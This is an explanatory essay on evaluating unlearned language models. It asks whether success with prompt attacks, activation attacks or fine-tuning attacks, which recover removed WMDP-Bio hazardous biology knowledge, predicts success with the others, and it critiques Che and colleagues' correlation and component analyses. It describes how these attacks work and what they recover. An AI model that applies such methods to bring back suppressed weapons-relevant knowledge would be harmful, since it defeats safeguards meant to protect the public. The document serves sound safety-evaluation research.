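# How success against one attack on an unlearned model predicts success against others

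## What it means for one attack to predict another

Machine unlearning is further training, or direct editing, meant to remove a chosen body of knowledge from a language model. Developers became interested in it because language models learn from a large part of the internet, including text that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The usual safeguard, refusal training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in place, so anyone who gets past the refusal can access it. If unlearning removes the knowledge, getting past the refusal no longer exposes it.

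Evaluators check an unlearned model by attacking it and seeing whether the knowledge returns. The attacks differ in the resources and access they need, and researchers keep inventing more. Evaluators would save a great deal of work if success with one attack predicted success with the rest. But "predicted" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

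### Unlearning and WMDP-Bio

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method and the field's standard test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 in the biology part, WMDP-Bio. The biology questions cover precursors to the dangerous facts and closely related information, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would be a hazard. A model that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

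The unlearning method, which the first version of the paper calls CUT and later work calls RMU, trains the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The forget term pushes the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) away from their original values on hazardous text. The retain term penalises any change in the activations on harmless text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In the first version's results, the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio and by only 1.5 points on a test of general knowledge.

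Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the material but much less so for an unlearned model, because the score depends only on which of four answer letters the model rates most probable. A model with no knowledge of virology picks more or less at random and scores about 25%, and so does a model that still has the knowledge but can no longer use it to pick the right letter.

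The paper's own checks gave mixed results. Small classifiers trained to predict the answers from the activations did barely better than chance. An automated prompt search, run on one biology question and one cybersecurity question, produced nothing coherent from an unlearned model in 2,500 steps, though it broke the original in fewer than 50. However, fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity score of another unlearned model.

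Later that year Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, went back to the public RMU version of Zephyr, which scored 29.9% in their tests. A modified prompt search raised the score to 53.9%. Removing one direction from the activations at each layer, without changing any weights, raised it to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They had built the prompt from only six questions, and one direction per layer is too little to store the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

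### Three families of attack

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker changes, which is the simplest way to sort them.

A prompt attack changes only the text that goes into the model. A person may write that text, a second model may propose and revise it, or a program may search for it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). An ordinary customer has enough access to send the text, but finding it can require more. Some automated searches use gradients, which show how the output would shift if a given token changed, and calculating gradients requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can build the prompt on an open model and hope that it also works on the target.

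An activation attack alters the signals inside the model while it runs, without changing the text or the weights. It can do this at the embedding layer, where each token becomes a list of numbers, or at a deeper layer. The attacker has to control the machine that runs the model. Every prompt corresponds to one setting of the embedding layer, so an attacker who could choose the best possible values there would do at least as well as the best prompt of the same length. Real attacks usually limit the size of the change and search imperfectly, so this guarantee does not apply to measured results.

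A fine-tuning attack changes the weights through a small amount of further training. It requires access to either the weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. The attack is called relearning if the training text comes from the unlearned field, and unrelated fine-tuning if the text has nothing to do with that field. Relearning might teach the model facts it had really lost, whereas unrelated text can only uncover what is still there.

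Attacks on activations or weights are called tampering attacks. They also include pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero without any training.

What an attack result means depends on the attacker's access to the model. Łucki and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the unlearned model's weights and a copy of the original model, or an equivalent. This is close to a real threat for a model whose weights anyone can download. But RMU's developers mainly had hosted models in mind, and an attacker who can only send text to a hosted model cannot remove directions from its activations. For such a model, a tampering test is useful only if its results help predict whether prompt attacks will succeed.

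### Scoring an attack

For unlearned models the usual measure is attack gain:

attack gain = score after the attack − score before the attack

Fine-tuning on five passages from the unlearned field raised the score of Łucki and colleagues' RMU model from 29.9% to 62.4%, a gain of 32.5 points out of the 34.5 that unlearning had removed. An attack that only uncovers knowledge can hardly raise the score by more than unlearning lowered it, so a half-unlearned model will show small gains under every attack. A sample with many such models can make attacks look more alike than they are. A gain of two or three points may also be due to chance, because a score near 25% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

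Some papers instead report relative increases, which can mislead. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple prompt changes raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1750%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model with that increase must have started below 5.5%, but it could have risen from 1% to 18.5% or from 5% to 92.5%.

For refusal-trained models the knowledge is not in doubt, and evaluators count how often the model complies. Given n harmful requests p₁ … pₙ and the attacked model's responses r₁ … rₙ,

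attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(rᵢ, pᵢ)

where J is a judge, human or automated, that returns 1 if the response counts as a success and 0 if it does not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures them validly. Many published comparisons fail on the first count. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on each request. If the evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts the best, the rate becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, with the same attack and the same model. This bears directly on prediction. An attack with ten attempts may exceed an attack with one simply because it had more attempts, even if the two rank the models identically.

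### Why evaluators want a predictor

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens, more than there are particles in the known universe. No evaluator can try them all, so every evaluation rests on a sample:

best result among the attacks tried ≤ best result among all possible attacks

An evaluator measures the left side, but a developer wants to know the right side. A larger attack suite narrows the gap without closing it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each unlearned model by the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreak prompts achieves. This score is still a lower limit, though a better one than a single prompt gives. The gap can be large. For RMU, the first prompt search found nothing, and a modified one recovered 24 points.

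If an attack that takes few resources to run today reliably predicted how a model would fare against prompts nobody has written yet, an evaluator could rely on its results and worry less about the unwritten prompts.

### Four meanings of "predicts"

Two attacks, A and B, target the same set of models. A's gain on model i is xᵢ, B's is yᵢ, and their average gains over those models are x̄ and ȳ.

The commonest claim is that the two gains rise and fall together in a straight line. The Pearson correlation measures this:

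r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. Adding 20 points to each of B's gains, or doubling them all, does not change r, so a high correlation does not show which attack is stronger.

Another claim is that A and B put the models in the same order. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Where no two models tie, it reduces to

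ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models.

A's success may also serve as an upper estimate of B's, meaning that xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for all or nearly all models. This is an empirical pattern, and it may not hold for a new attack.

The most demanding claim concerns a held-out attack, one not used to build the prediction rule. The evaluator fixes the rule, uses it to predict the results of held-out attack B from those of attack A, and only then runs B to measure the prediction error.

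Each of the four can hold while the other three fail. In the invented table below, each column is a separate scenario with four models, and each cell gives A's gain and then B's, in percentage points. The last row uses the simplest rule, that B's gain will equal A's.

| | Only the correlation holds | Only the ranking holds | Only the upper estimate holds | Only the prediction holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
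| Model 1 | 4, 21 | 1, 2 | 40, 8 | 20, 22 |
| Model 2 | 5, 20 | 2, 39 | 41, 2 | 21, 20 |
| Model 3 | 6, 19 | 3, 40 | 42, 14 | 22, 23 |
| Model 4 | 25, 42 | 40, 41 | 43, 4 | 23, 21 |
| Pearson r | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Spearman ρ | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Models on which A ≥ B | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average error of the rule | 15.5 | 19.0 | 34.5 | 1.5 |

One fragile model produces nearly all of the 0.99 correlation, and the other three models rank in opposite orders under A and B. Adding 15.5 points to each of A's gains would cut the average error to 1.5, but the evaluator can learn this offset only by running B, the attack the predictor was meant to replace.

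The ranking column would be useful to a developer choosing the most robust of four models, but it would badly mislead a developer who took A's gain of 2 on the second model as a sign of safety.

With the upper estimate, nobody underestimates B, but all four models look equally bad and A gives no help in telling them apart.

The prediction column shows how easy it can be to predict accurately. The four models are so alike that guessing 21.5 for all of them gives an average error of 1.0, which is lower than the rule's. A predictor should get credit only if its error is lower than that of such a constant guess.

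Real data can also show a high correlation without agreement on the strongest attack. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained small refusal-trained models on the same data from different random starting points and recorded how often each jailbreak prompt got past the refusal. Between two models that differed in their pretraining start, these rates had an average correlation of 0.811. Yet the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs, so the high correlation would have been little help to an evaluator looking for the single worst attack. The correlation was calculated across prompts, whereas the table's is across models, but the arithmetic is the same.

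### The studies of 2024

The idea of using one attack to predict others grew out of work that compared several attacks. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, February 2024) applied eight tests to a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Only some of the tests were attacks; others looked for side effects or looked for knowledge in the model's activations. Jailbreak prompts brought back a modest amount of Harry Potter content, while fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books brought the model close to the original. The study showed that attacks differ greatly in strength, but it tested only one unlearned model, so it could not show whether one attack's success tracks another's across models.

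In a July forum post, *Can Generalized Adversarial Testing Enable More Rigorous LLM Safety Evals?*, Casper (2024) proposed attacking a model's weights and activations even when the public would reach it only through text. He drew on engineering, where a building has to bear several times its expected load. A model that withstands attackers who can change its weights and activations will plausibly also withstand attackers limited to text. Casper offered this as a hypothesis and called for work to test it.

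The study by Łucki and colleagues followed in September. A 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still calls it the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of unlearning methods. The study compared three versions of Zephyr: the RMU model, a model unlearned with a method called NPO, and a refusal-trained model. The RMU model regained the most and the NPO model the least under fine-tuning, removal of directions, the optimised prompt and pruning. Under the logit lens, which reads a model's answer off its intermediate layers, the RMU model regained the least, with a gain of 1.9 points against 20.3 for the refusal-trained model. Judged by the logit lens alone, the RMU model would have seemed the safest of the three.

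The agreement among the other four is suggestive, but any two attacks will rank three models in the same order one time in six by chance. A proper test needed many more models, and Che and colleagues supplied 65 in 2025. Casper (2025) presented that work in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* and distinguished between whether a tampering attack's success rises and falls with the success of prompts and whether the tampering attack succeeds more than prompts do.

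## How success correlates across eleven attacks on unlearned models

Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks on each of 65 unlearned models and used the 715 resulting attack gains to calculate how closely success with one attack correlates with success with another. They found strong correlations among prompt attacks and weaker ones among tampering attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the gains, which they took as a sign that different attacks work through related mechanisms. The correlations are informative within limits, but the inference from three patterns to related mechanisms is much weaker.

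### Sixty-five models from one

All 65 models began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The team applied eight unlearning methods to it, each with 1,600 passages of biology text to remove and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages to preserve. They saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at eight evenly spaced points in each method's training, which produced 64 models. The developers of TAR, one of the eight methods, had released the 65th model themselves.

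The team tuned the methods so that unlearning would progress gradually from one checkpoint to the next. Measuring correlations requires models that differ, and eight finished models would have been a very small sample. The drawback is that the 65 models form eight families, and models in the same family differ mainly in how far training had progressed.

The table below describes each method's best checkpoint by unlearning score, which the next part explains. The model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning.

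| Method | What the training does | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Unlearning score | Gain from the best prompt attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text while keeping it good at harmless text | 25% | 0.17 | 2 |
| RMU | Pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original values | 26% | 0.84 | 8 |
| RMU + LAT | Does the same while an attacker disturbs the activations | 32% | 0.73 | 7 |
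| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble random noise | 29% | 0.78 | 1 |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge | 24% | 0.95 | 14 |
| RR | Turns activations on hazardous text at right angles to the originals | 26% | 0.96 | 2 |
| TAR | Trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker | 28% | 0.09 | 1 |
| K-FADE | Removes the directions in the activations that matter most for hazardous text and least for other text | 31% | 0.85 | 1 |

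### The unlearning score

A model can fall to 25% on WMDP-Bio because it has lost its knowledge of biology or because it has lost most of its abilities. The unlearning score separates the two by subtracting the general damage:

unlearning score = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

W is the original model's WMDP-Bio score and W′ the unlearned model's, both as fractions. U and U′ are the two models' scores for general ability:

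U = ¼ MMLU + ¼ AGIEval + ½ MT-Bench

MMLU and AGIEval are multiple-choice tests. MT-Bench requires long answers, and the team gave it half the weight because it is the only one of the three that measures fluency. The unlearning score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that does no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio and loses no performance elsewhere.

The best RMU checkpoint's WMDP-Bio score fell by 0.44 and its general ability by 0.06, so its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45, or 0.84. The best TAR checkpoint's WMDP-Bio score fell almost as much, by 0.42, but its general ability fell by 0.38, so its unlearning score is only 0.09. Its MT-Bench score dropped from 0.78 to 0.12, and it had trouble writing fluent text.

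When Che and colleagues plotted tampering attacks against prompt attacks, they reported a Pearson correlation that weighted each model by its unlearning score. This is sensible, since few people care how well attacks work on a model too damaged to use, but it also shrinks the effective sample. No GradDiff checkpoint scored above 0.17 and no TAR checkpoint above 0.09, so the sixteen checkpoints from these methods have a combined weight of at most 8 × 0.17 + 8 × 0.09 = 2.08. Two good RR checkpoints have nearly as much weight, so in practice the weighted results describe the other six unlearning methods.

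### The eleven attacks

Five of the eleven are prompt attacks. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose tokens, while BEAST builds its text from tokens the model rates as probable. PAIR has a second model propose and revise the text, and the researchers wrote the fifth prompt by hand.

The team required every attack to be universal, meaning that one fixed change had to work for all the questions. A prompt tailored to a single question can force a particular answer out of a model that knows nothing about the subject. This is much harder to do with one piece of text across hundreds of different questions, so a gain from a universal attack is better evidence that the model still had the knowledge. But the best prompt attack also raised the score of the original model, which had unlearned nothing, from 70% to 75%, so a few points of any gain may come from text that happens to suit the test.

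The six tampering attacks make different changes:

- The embedding attack and the latent attack each add a limited disturbance to the model's signals, one at the embedding layer and the other at the fifth layer. Both act on the standard sentence that introduces the test.
- Pruning sets 15% of the weights to zero.
- Unrelated fine-tuning trains the model on Wikipedia text.
- Two relearning attacks train it on biology papers. One updates all the weights. The other uses LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone.

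The attacks differ widely in how much compute they need. GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (runs of text through the model), while pruning took 224. Passes on texts of different lengths are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that an evaluator would prefer to run pruning instead of GCG if its results predicted GCG's.

### Which attacks rise and fall together

Across the 65 models, correlations between prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlated at 0.88. A straight-line prediction from one attack's results therefore accounts for 61% to 94% of the variation in another's (the square of the correlation).

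The design probably makes prompt attacks look more alike than real attackers' prompts would be. Each of the five attacks used a fixed piece of text in a single exchange, and the searches worked from the same small set of WMDP-Bio questions. None of the attacks tailored the text to each question or led the model through a long conversation. A correlation of 0.9 between two automated searches for a fixed string is weak evidence about an attacker who does either.

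The last column of the table suggests another reason for the high correlations. On five of the eight best checkpoints, the strongest prompt attack gained two points or less. It gained more only on the ELM, RMU and RMU + LAT checkpoints. If the earlier checkpoints follow the same pattern, prompt attacks agree in large part because they work on models from these three methods and hardly at all on the rest. This would be useful to an evaluator, but it would not help rank the models from the other five methods.

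Tampering attacks had more varied and generally weaker correlations, both with prompt attacks and with each other. Four of the six (the embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and unrelated fine-tuning) still correlated fairly well with prompt attacks. They tended to gain more on the models where the best of the five prompt attacks gained more. Casper singled out pruning as a possible proxy for prompt attacks that the evaluator doesn't know about.

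Two plausible reasons could explain why these four attacks behave like prompts, though the study tested neither. The activation attacks disturb the model's signals at the sentence that introduces the test, much as adding text there would. Pruning and unrelated fine-tuning, like prompts, teach the model no biology. If setting some weights to zero brings the answers back, the unlearning must have been fragile, and an unusual prompt may well bring them back too.

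Success with relearning correlated less strongly with success in the other attacks. Even the two versions of relearning, which both train on biology papers, did not correlate well with each other. Their correlations with the embedding and latent attacks varied and were mostly weaker than those between prompt attacks, as with tampering attacks in general.

One likely cause is that relearning works too well. The best tampering attack brought seven of the eight best checkpoints back to between 57% and 71%, and fine-tuning was especially effective. When an attack restores nearly all of the lost score, its gain mostly measures how far unlearning had lowered that score. A model that fell to 24% has more to regain than one that fell to 32%, however well either resists prompts. The gain from relearning may therefore do little to predict how models differ in their resistance to prompts.

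The attack settings are another possible cause. The team ran four versions of LoRA relearning and four of full relearning, with one to fifty training steps, and used the same settings on every model. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing tamper resistance, instead searches for good settings for each pair of attack and model. Fixed settings may make an attack too weak against one unlearning method and well suited to another. This would lower the correlations for relearning even if the best possible version of each attack ranked the models identically.

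All these figures are correlations, so they support only the first of the four claims about prediction. The study did not report rank correlations. It called the prompt attacks "held out" because no one had trained the unlearned models against them, which is different from fixing a prediction rule and then testing it on a new attack. The study also fit prediction rules and brought in an outside attack, but those tests need to be discussed separately.

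### Grouping the attacks

Che and colleagues used agglomerative clustering to group attacks with similar results. The procedure starts with each attack in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose results are most alike until only one group remains. Attacks with less similar results end up in the same group later.

Attacks with similar algorithms mostly clustered together early, but pruning and unrelated fine-tuning clustered with the gradient-free prompt attacks. The two relearning attacks joined each other late, so by this measure they are less similar to each other than prompt attacks are to latent attacks.

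Whether an attack changes text, activations or weights is therefore an unreliable guide to which other attacks will have similar results. Unrelated fine-tuning and relearning differ only in the training text, yet the results of unrelated fine-tuning look more like those of a hand-written prompt than those of relearning. An evaluator who picks one attack on text, one on activations and one on weights can't assume that this small set covers everything.

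### From eleven attacks to three components

Principal component analysis asks how many separate patterns are needed to describe the gains. If all the attacks rose and fell in perfect step, one number per model would be enough. If they were unrelated, the analysis would need eleven. The calculation has five steps:

1. Put the gains in a grid A with a row for each model and a column for each attack, so that Aᵢⱼ is model i's gain under attack j.
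2. Subtract the average of each column from the entries in that column. A positive entry now means that the attack did better than usual on that model.
3. Multiply each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. Variance depends on squares, so this makes a model's influence proportional to the score itself.
4. Find the weighted sum of the eleven columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the eleven weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component.
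5. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those at right angles to the first component, so that it does not repeat the same pattern. Continue until there are eleven components.

If λₖ is the variance of component k, its share of the variation is

share of component k = λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₁)

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two attacks. Take GCG and AutoPrompt, rescale each set of gains to a variance of 1, and call the results z₁ and z₂. With a positive correlation r, the first component is (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Its variance is

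(1 + 1 + 2r) / 2 = 1 + r

The second component is (z₁ − z₂)/√2, with a variance of 1 − r. The total variance is 2, so the first component's share is (1 + r)/2, or 94% at the reported correlation of 0.88. This percentage sounds more impressive than the correlation but contains the same information. The baseline for comparison is 50%, the first component's share when the two attacks are uncorrelated.

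For the full grid of eleven attacks, the first three components together accounted for 89% of the variance, so weighted sums of three numbers per model can approximate all eleven gains. The remaining 11% corresponds to a typical error of about a third of the typical spread, since the square root of 0.11 is 0.33. If gains typically differed from their average by ten points, the approximations would typically be off by a little over three points.

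The first component, which accounts for the most variation, set the two relearning attacks apart from the other nine. This fits the weaker correlations for relearning.

Although the gains have low dimension, an evaluator still has to run all eleven attacks to place a new model exactly on the three components, because each component is a weighted sum of all eleven gains. A few well-chosen attacks might approximate the model's position, but the low dimension is no reason to expect that a single attack would. This is particularly true of a relearning attack, which the first component sets apart from the prompts.

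### Do the attacks share a mechanism?

Che and colleagues concluded from the 89% that different attacks "exploit models via related mechanisms". In an appendix, they wrote that prompt attacks seem to exploit similar weaknesses, whereas tampering attacks probe models through different mechanisms. These statements are compatible only if "related" is meant quite loosely. Casper described the result more cautiously, as some evidence that the attacks are not doing "completely orthogonal" things.

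Even the cautious version needs a baseline. The invented cases below show how much of the variance three components can explain under different assumptions. In the first three, all eleven attacks vary equally across the models.

| Invented case | Share of the first three components |
|---|---|
| Eleven unrelated attacks | 27% |
| Five prompt attacks that correlate at 0.88, and six unrelated attacks | 59% |
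| Nine attacks that correlate at 0.85, and two relearning attacks unrelated to anything | 89% |
| Eleven unrelated attacks, two with a standard deviation of 20 points and nine with 3.5 | 89% |

In the second case, five of the attacks are near-duplicates that correlate at 0.88. They form one large component with a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.88, or 4.52. Adding two of the unrelated attacks brings the total to 6.52 out of 11. This share is more than double that of the first case, only because the suite now contains five versions of much the same attack. Five of the study's eleven attacks were prompts, and a different mix would have produced a different percentage.

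In the third case, one component describes nine of the attacks, and each of the two relearning attacks has its own. The share matches the published 89%, although relearning is unrelated to the other nine attacks. The real correlations are less tidy, but the case shows that a share of 89% is possible even if relearning success doesn't predict prompt-attack success at all.

The last case is possible without any relationships between attacks because principal component analysis gives more influence to attacks whose gains vary more. Che and colleagues described centring and weighting the gains but did not mention rescaling each attack to the same variance. On the best checkpoints, the strongest prompt attack gained between 1 and 14 points, and the strongest tampering attack between 8 and 47. The real imbalance is probably smaller than in the invented case, and the real prompt attacks clearly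 correlate. But if they didn't rescale, some of the 89% may reflect the large gains from relearning. The three components could also describe relearning well and a low-variance prompt attack badly, because the missing 11% need not be spread evenly across attacks.

### Other reasons for gains to move together

A strong correlation between two attacks would not show that they exploit the same weakness, because a shallow unlearning method may leave a model open to both attacks even if they have nothing else in common.

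The checkpoints create a connection of this kind automatically, because half-unlearned models show small gains under every attack. Suppose that the eight checkpoints of a method have lost one eighth of the knowledge, two eighths and so on up to all of it. Attacks A and B each recover a random share of what is missing, anywhere from nothing to everything, and their shares are unrelated. If s is the fraction lost and u and v are the shares recovered, then

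gain of A = s × u
gain of B = s × v

Both gains depend on s, so they correlate at 0.38 even though u and v are independent. Weighting each model by s, which is roughly what the unlearning score does, only reduces the correlation to 0.24. Dividing each gain by the amount that unlearning had removed would address this more directly, but the result would be unstable for early checkpoints, where that amount is close to zero.

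Evaluators also subtract the same pre-attack score from the result of every attack, so chance variation in that score can make gains correlate. If a set of models knew no biology and the attacks only made them guess again, a model that was lucky the first time would tend to lose points under every attack, and an unlucky one would tend to gain. Across many such models, the gains from any two attacks would correlate at 0.5. This effect is negligible for an attack that gains 40 points, but less so for prompt attacks on the unlearning methods where they gained only one or two.

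All the correlations are less certain because checkpoints made with the same method resemble each other. With 65 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.66. If the checkpoints of each method were so alike that the sample amounted to eight models, the interval would run from −0.32 to 0.89. For the lowest correlation between prompt attacks, 0.78, it would run from 0.17 to 0.96. The effective sample size is somewhere between eight and 65, since checkpoints of one method do differ. Che and colleagues reported p values near zero for several of the correlations but used them only for "geometric intuition". They declined to attach a formal test because the models are not independent.

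The order of operations in the component analysis may also matter. The team centred the gains before weighting the rows. If they centred on the plain average, the gains of the highly weighted models may not average to zero. These models lost the most knowledge, so their gains will usually be above average for any attack that works. The first component would then capture some of this shared offset along with the real variation between models. Centring on the weighted average would avoid this.

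The choice of attacks also affected the results. The team tried many-shot attacks, which fill the prompt with examples, and translation attacks, which put the request into another language, but left both out because they consistently failed. This was a reasonable way to save effort, but it limits the analysis to attacks that worked on at least some models. In the third invented case, adding two failed attacks with small random gains, rescaled to the same variance as the rest, would cut the first three components' share of the variance from 89% to 75%. Without rescaling, the share would hardly change, because attacks with gains near zero contribute almost no variance. The omission matters to an evaluator mainly because these two attacks might succeed on another base model, and the study cannot show whether the other eleven would have predicted that.

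All the correlations come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so the same caution applies to the base model and the subject. Che and colleagues noted that other models may behave differently.

### Evidence about mechanisms

Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that pruning and low-rank changes to a model's weights both reveal how brittle its safety training is. Che and colleagues presented their component analysis as extending this result to more attacks. The agreement between two kinds of weight change makes a common weakness plausible, but it is weaker evidence of a link between changes to the weights and changes to the text.

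Che and colleagues also briefly investigated what makes an unlearned model robust. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on the text to be forgotten, and measured the difference in rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. They had expected this difference to correlate with robustness, but it did not. This result rules out only one candidate, but the evidence for the proposed shared mechanism is still limited to patterns in the scores, and no one has yet identified an internal property of the models that explains them.

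Other researchers can check many of the statistical objections because the team released its 64 checkpoints in a public collection called LLM GAT. They could rescale the attacks, keep one checkpoint per method, or leave out four of the five prompt attacks, and see how much of the 89% remains. Testing whether two attacks share a mechanism requires a different experiment. If they exploit the same weakness, a defence that removes it should stop both. If the defence stops only one, the attacks differ in at least one important way, even if their gains were closely correlated.

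## Fine-tuning as an upper estimate of what prompts recover

Fine-tuning is a poor predictor of which unlearned models are vulnerable to prompt attacks, but it rarely recovers less than prompts do. Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks (one using LoRA, one updating all the weights) with the best of their five prompt attacks on each of their 65 unlearned models. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much on 64 of them. If the pattern also holds for future prompts, an evaluator can fine-tune a model and treat the result as a level those prompts probably won't exceed.

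The pattern is clear within the study, but for nearly every usable model, fine-tuning recovers so much that an evaluator can learn little from it about how much prompts would recover.

### What the result covers

Write Lᵢ and Fᵢ for model i's gains under LoRA and full fine-tuning, and P₁ᵢ to P₅ᵢ for its gains under the five prompt attacks. The claim is that

max(Lᵢ, Fᵢ) ≥ max(P₁ᵢ, …, P₅ᵢ)

for all but one of the models. Ties count in its favour. It applies to the two fine-tuning attacks together, so an evaluator who runs only one of them can't rely on it. In their introduction, Che and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning can over-estimate a model's "robustness" to prompts, but this must be a slip. Their results show that it over-estimates vulnerability, which is the safer direction to be wrong in.

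The comparison may slightly favor fine-tuning. For the gradient-based prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, the team reported average performance unless they specified otherwise, but a real attacker would use only the best prompt.

The rate of one exception in 65 is also an imprecise estimate. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval would be about 8% if the 65 models were independent, but 53% if they were equivalent to only eight independent models with one exception. On 60 of the 65 models, fine-tuning did at least as well as a proprietary prompt attack.

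*UnlearningSoup* (2026) also describes relearning as "substantially more aggressive" than prompt attacks on TOFU, an unlearning benchmark of questions about fictitious authors.

### How little training the attacks need

A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a grid of weights, W₀. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the grid. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, leaves W₀ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

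output = W₀x + (α/r) BAx

W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the attack begins from the model that the developer unlearned. The constant α scales the added part.

Che and colleagues used r = 16. If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, A and B together have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. An attacker with modest hardware can therefore fine-tune a fairly large model.

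The attacks needed very little training, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much. According to the main text, every fine-tuning experiment took at most 16 steps (updates to the weights) and 128 examples. The appendix, however, lists one full fine-tuning run of 25 steps and two LoRA runs of 50, each on 400 biology passages. The run on Wikipedia text also took 50 steps on 400 passages. The other five runs match the main text if 64 passages seen twice count as 128 examples. The 2024 workshop version of the study, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning* by Che, Casper and colleagues, gave the budget as 50 steps of LoRA.

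The main conclusion about compute still holds despite the discrepancy. A single step of full fine-tuning on 64 passages raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points on six of the eight best checkpoints. It is less certain that fine-tuning would still match prompts on 64 models without the longer runs, but anyone could check this on the models the team released.

### An upper estimate that tells little about size or order

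The table lists the eight best checkpoints from the largest tampering gain to the smallest, and their scores show how far the estimate exceeds what prompts recover. The tampering column reports the most successful of all six tampering attacks, while the 64-of-65 result covers only the two relearning attacks. However, fine-tuning was especially effective on these models.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Prompt gain (points) | Tampering gain (points) |
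|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 14 | 47 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 2 | 42 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 2 | 40 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 1 | 36 |
| PB&J (also called K-FADE) | 31% | 32% | 64% | 1 | 33 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7 | 32 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 8 | 31 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 61% | 4.5 | 33.6 |

Tampering produced a larger gain than prompts on all eight models. But using the tampering gain to forecast the prompt gain would overshoot by 29 points on average, while guessing 4.5 points for every model would be off by an average of only 3.9.

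Tampering gains also do a poor job of predicting how methods rank on prompt gains. The two gains have a Pearson correlation of about 0.41, which comes mostly from ELM and TAR. ELM has the largest gain of both kinds, while TAR has the smallest tampering gain and ties for the smallest prompt gain. Without these two, the correlation is about −0.62. Among the remaining six methods, RMU and RMU + LAT held up best against tampering and worst against prompts. A developer who relied on tampering gains to choose between RMU and RR for a hosted model would pick RMU, even though prompts recovered four times as much from it as from RR.

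The negative correlation is no more reliable than the positive one. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 runs from −0.41 to 0.87, and the prompt gains of one or two points are small enough for rounding to affect the result. The correlation also depends on which models are left out, and is 0.47 without TAR and GradDiff, the two methods that damaged the model's fluency. The data from these eight models are not enough to establish whether the two gains rise together, but the upper estimate holds for all eight.

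The fine-tuning estimate holds partly because it is so loose. An evaluator could get an upper estimate without running any attack by assuming that prompts will recover everything unlearning removed. For the seven methods other than TAR, that assumption gives an average gain of 42.4 points. The best tampering attack gave 37.3, so running the attacks tightened the estimate by only about five points.

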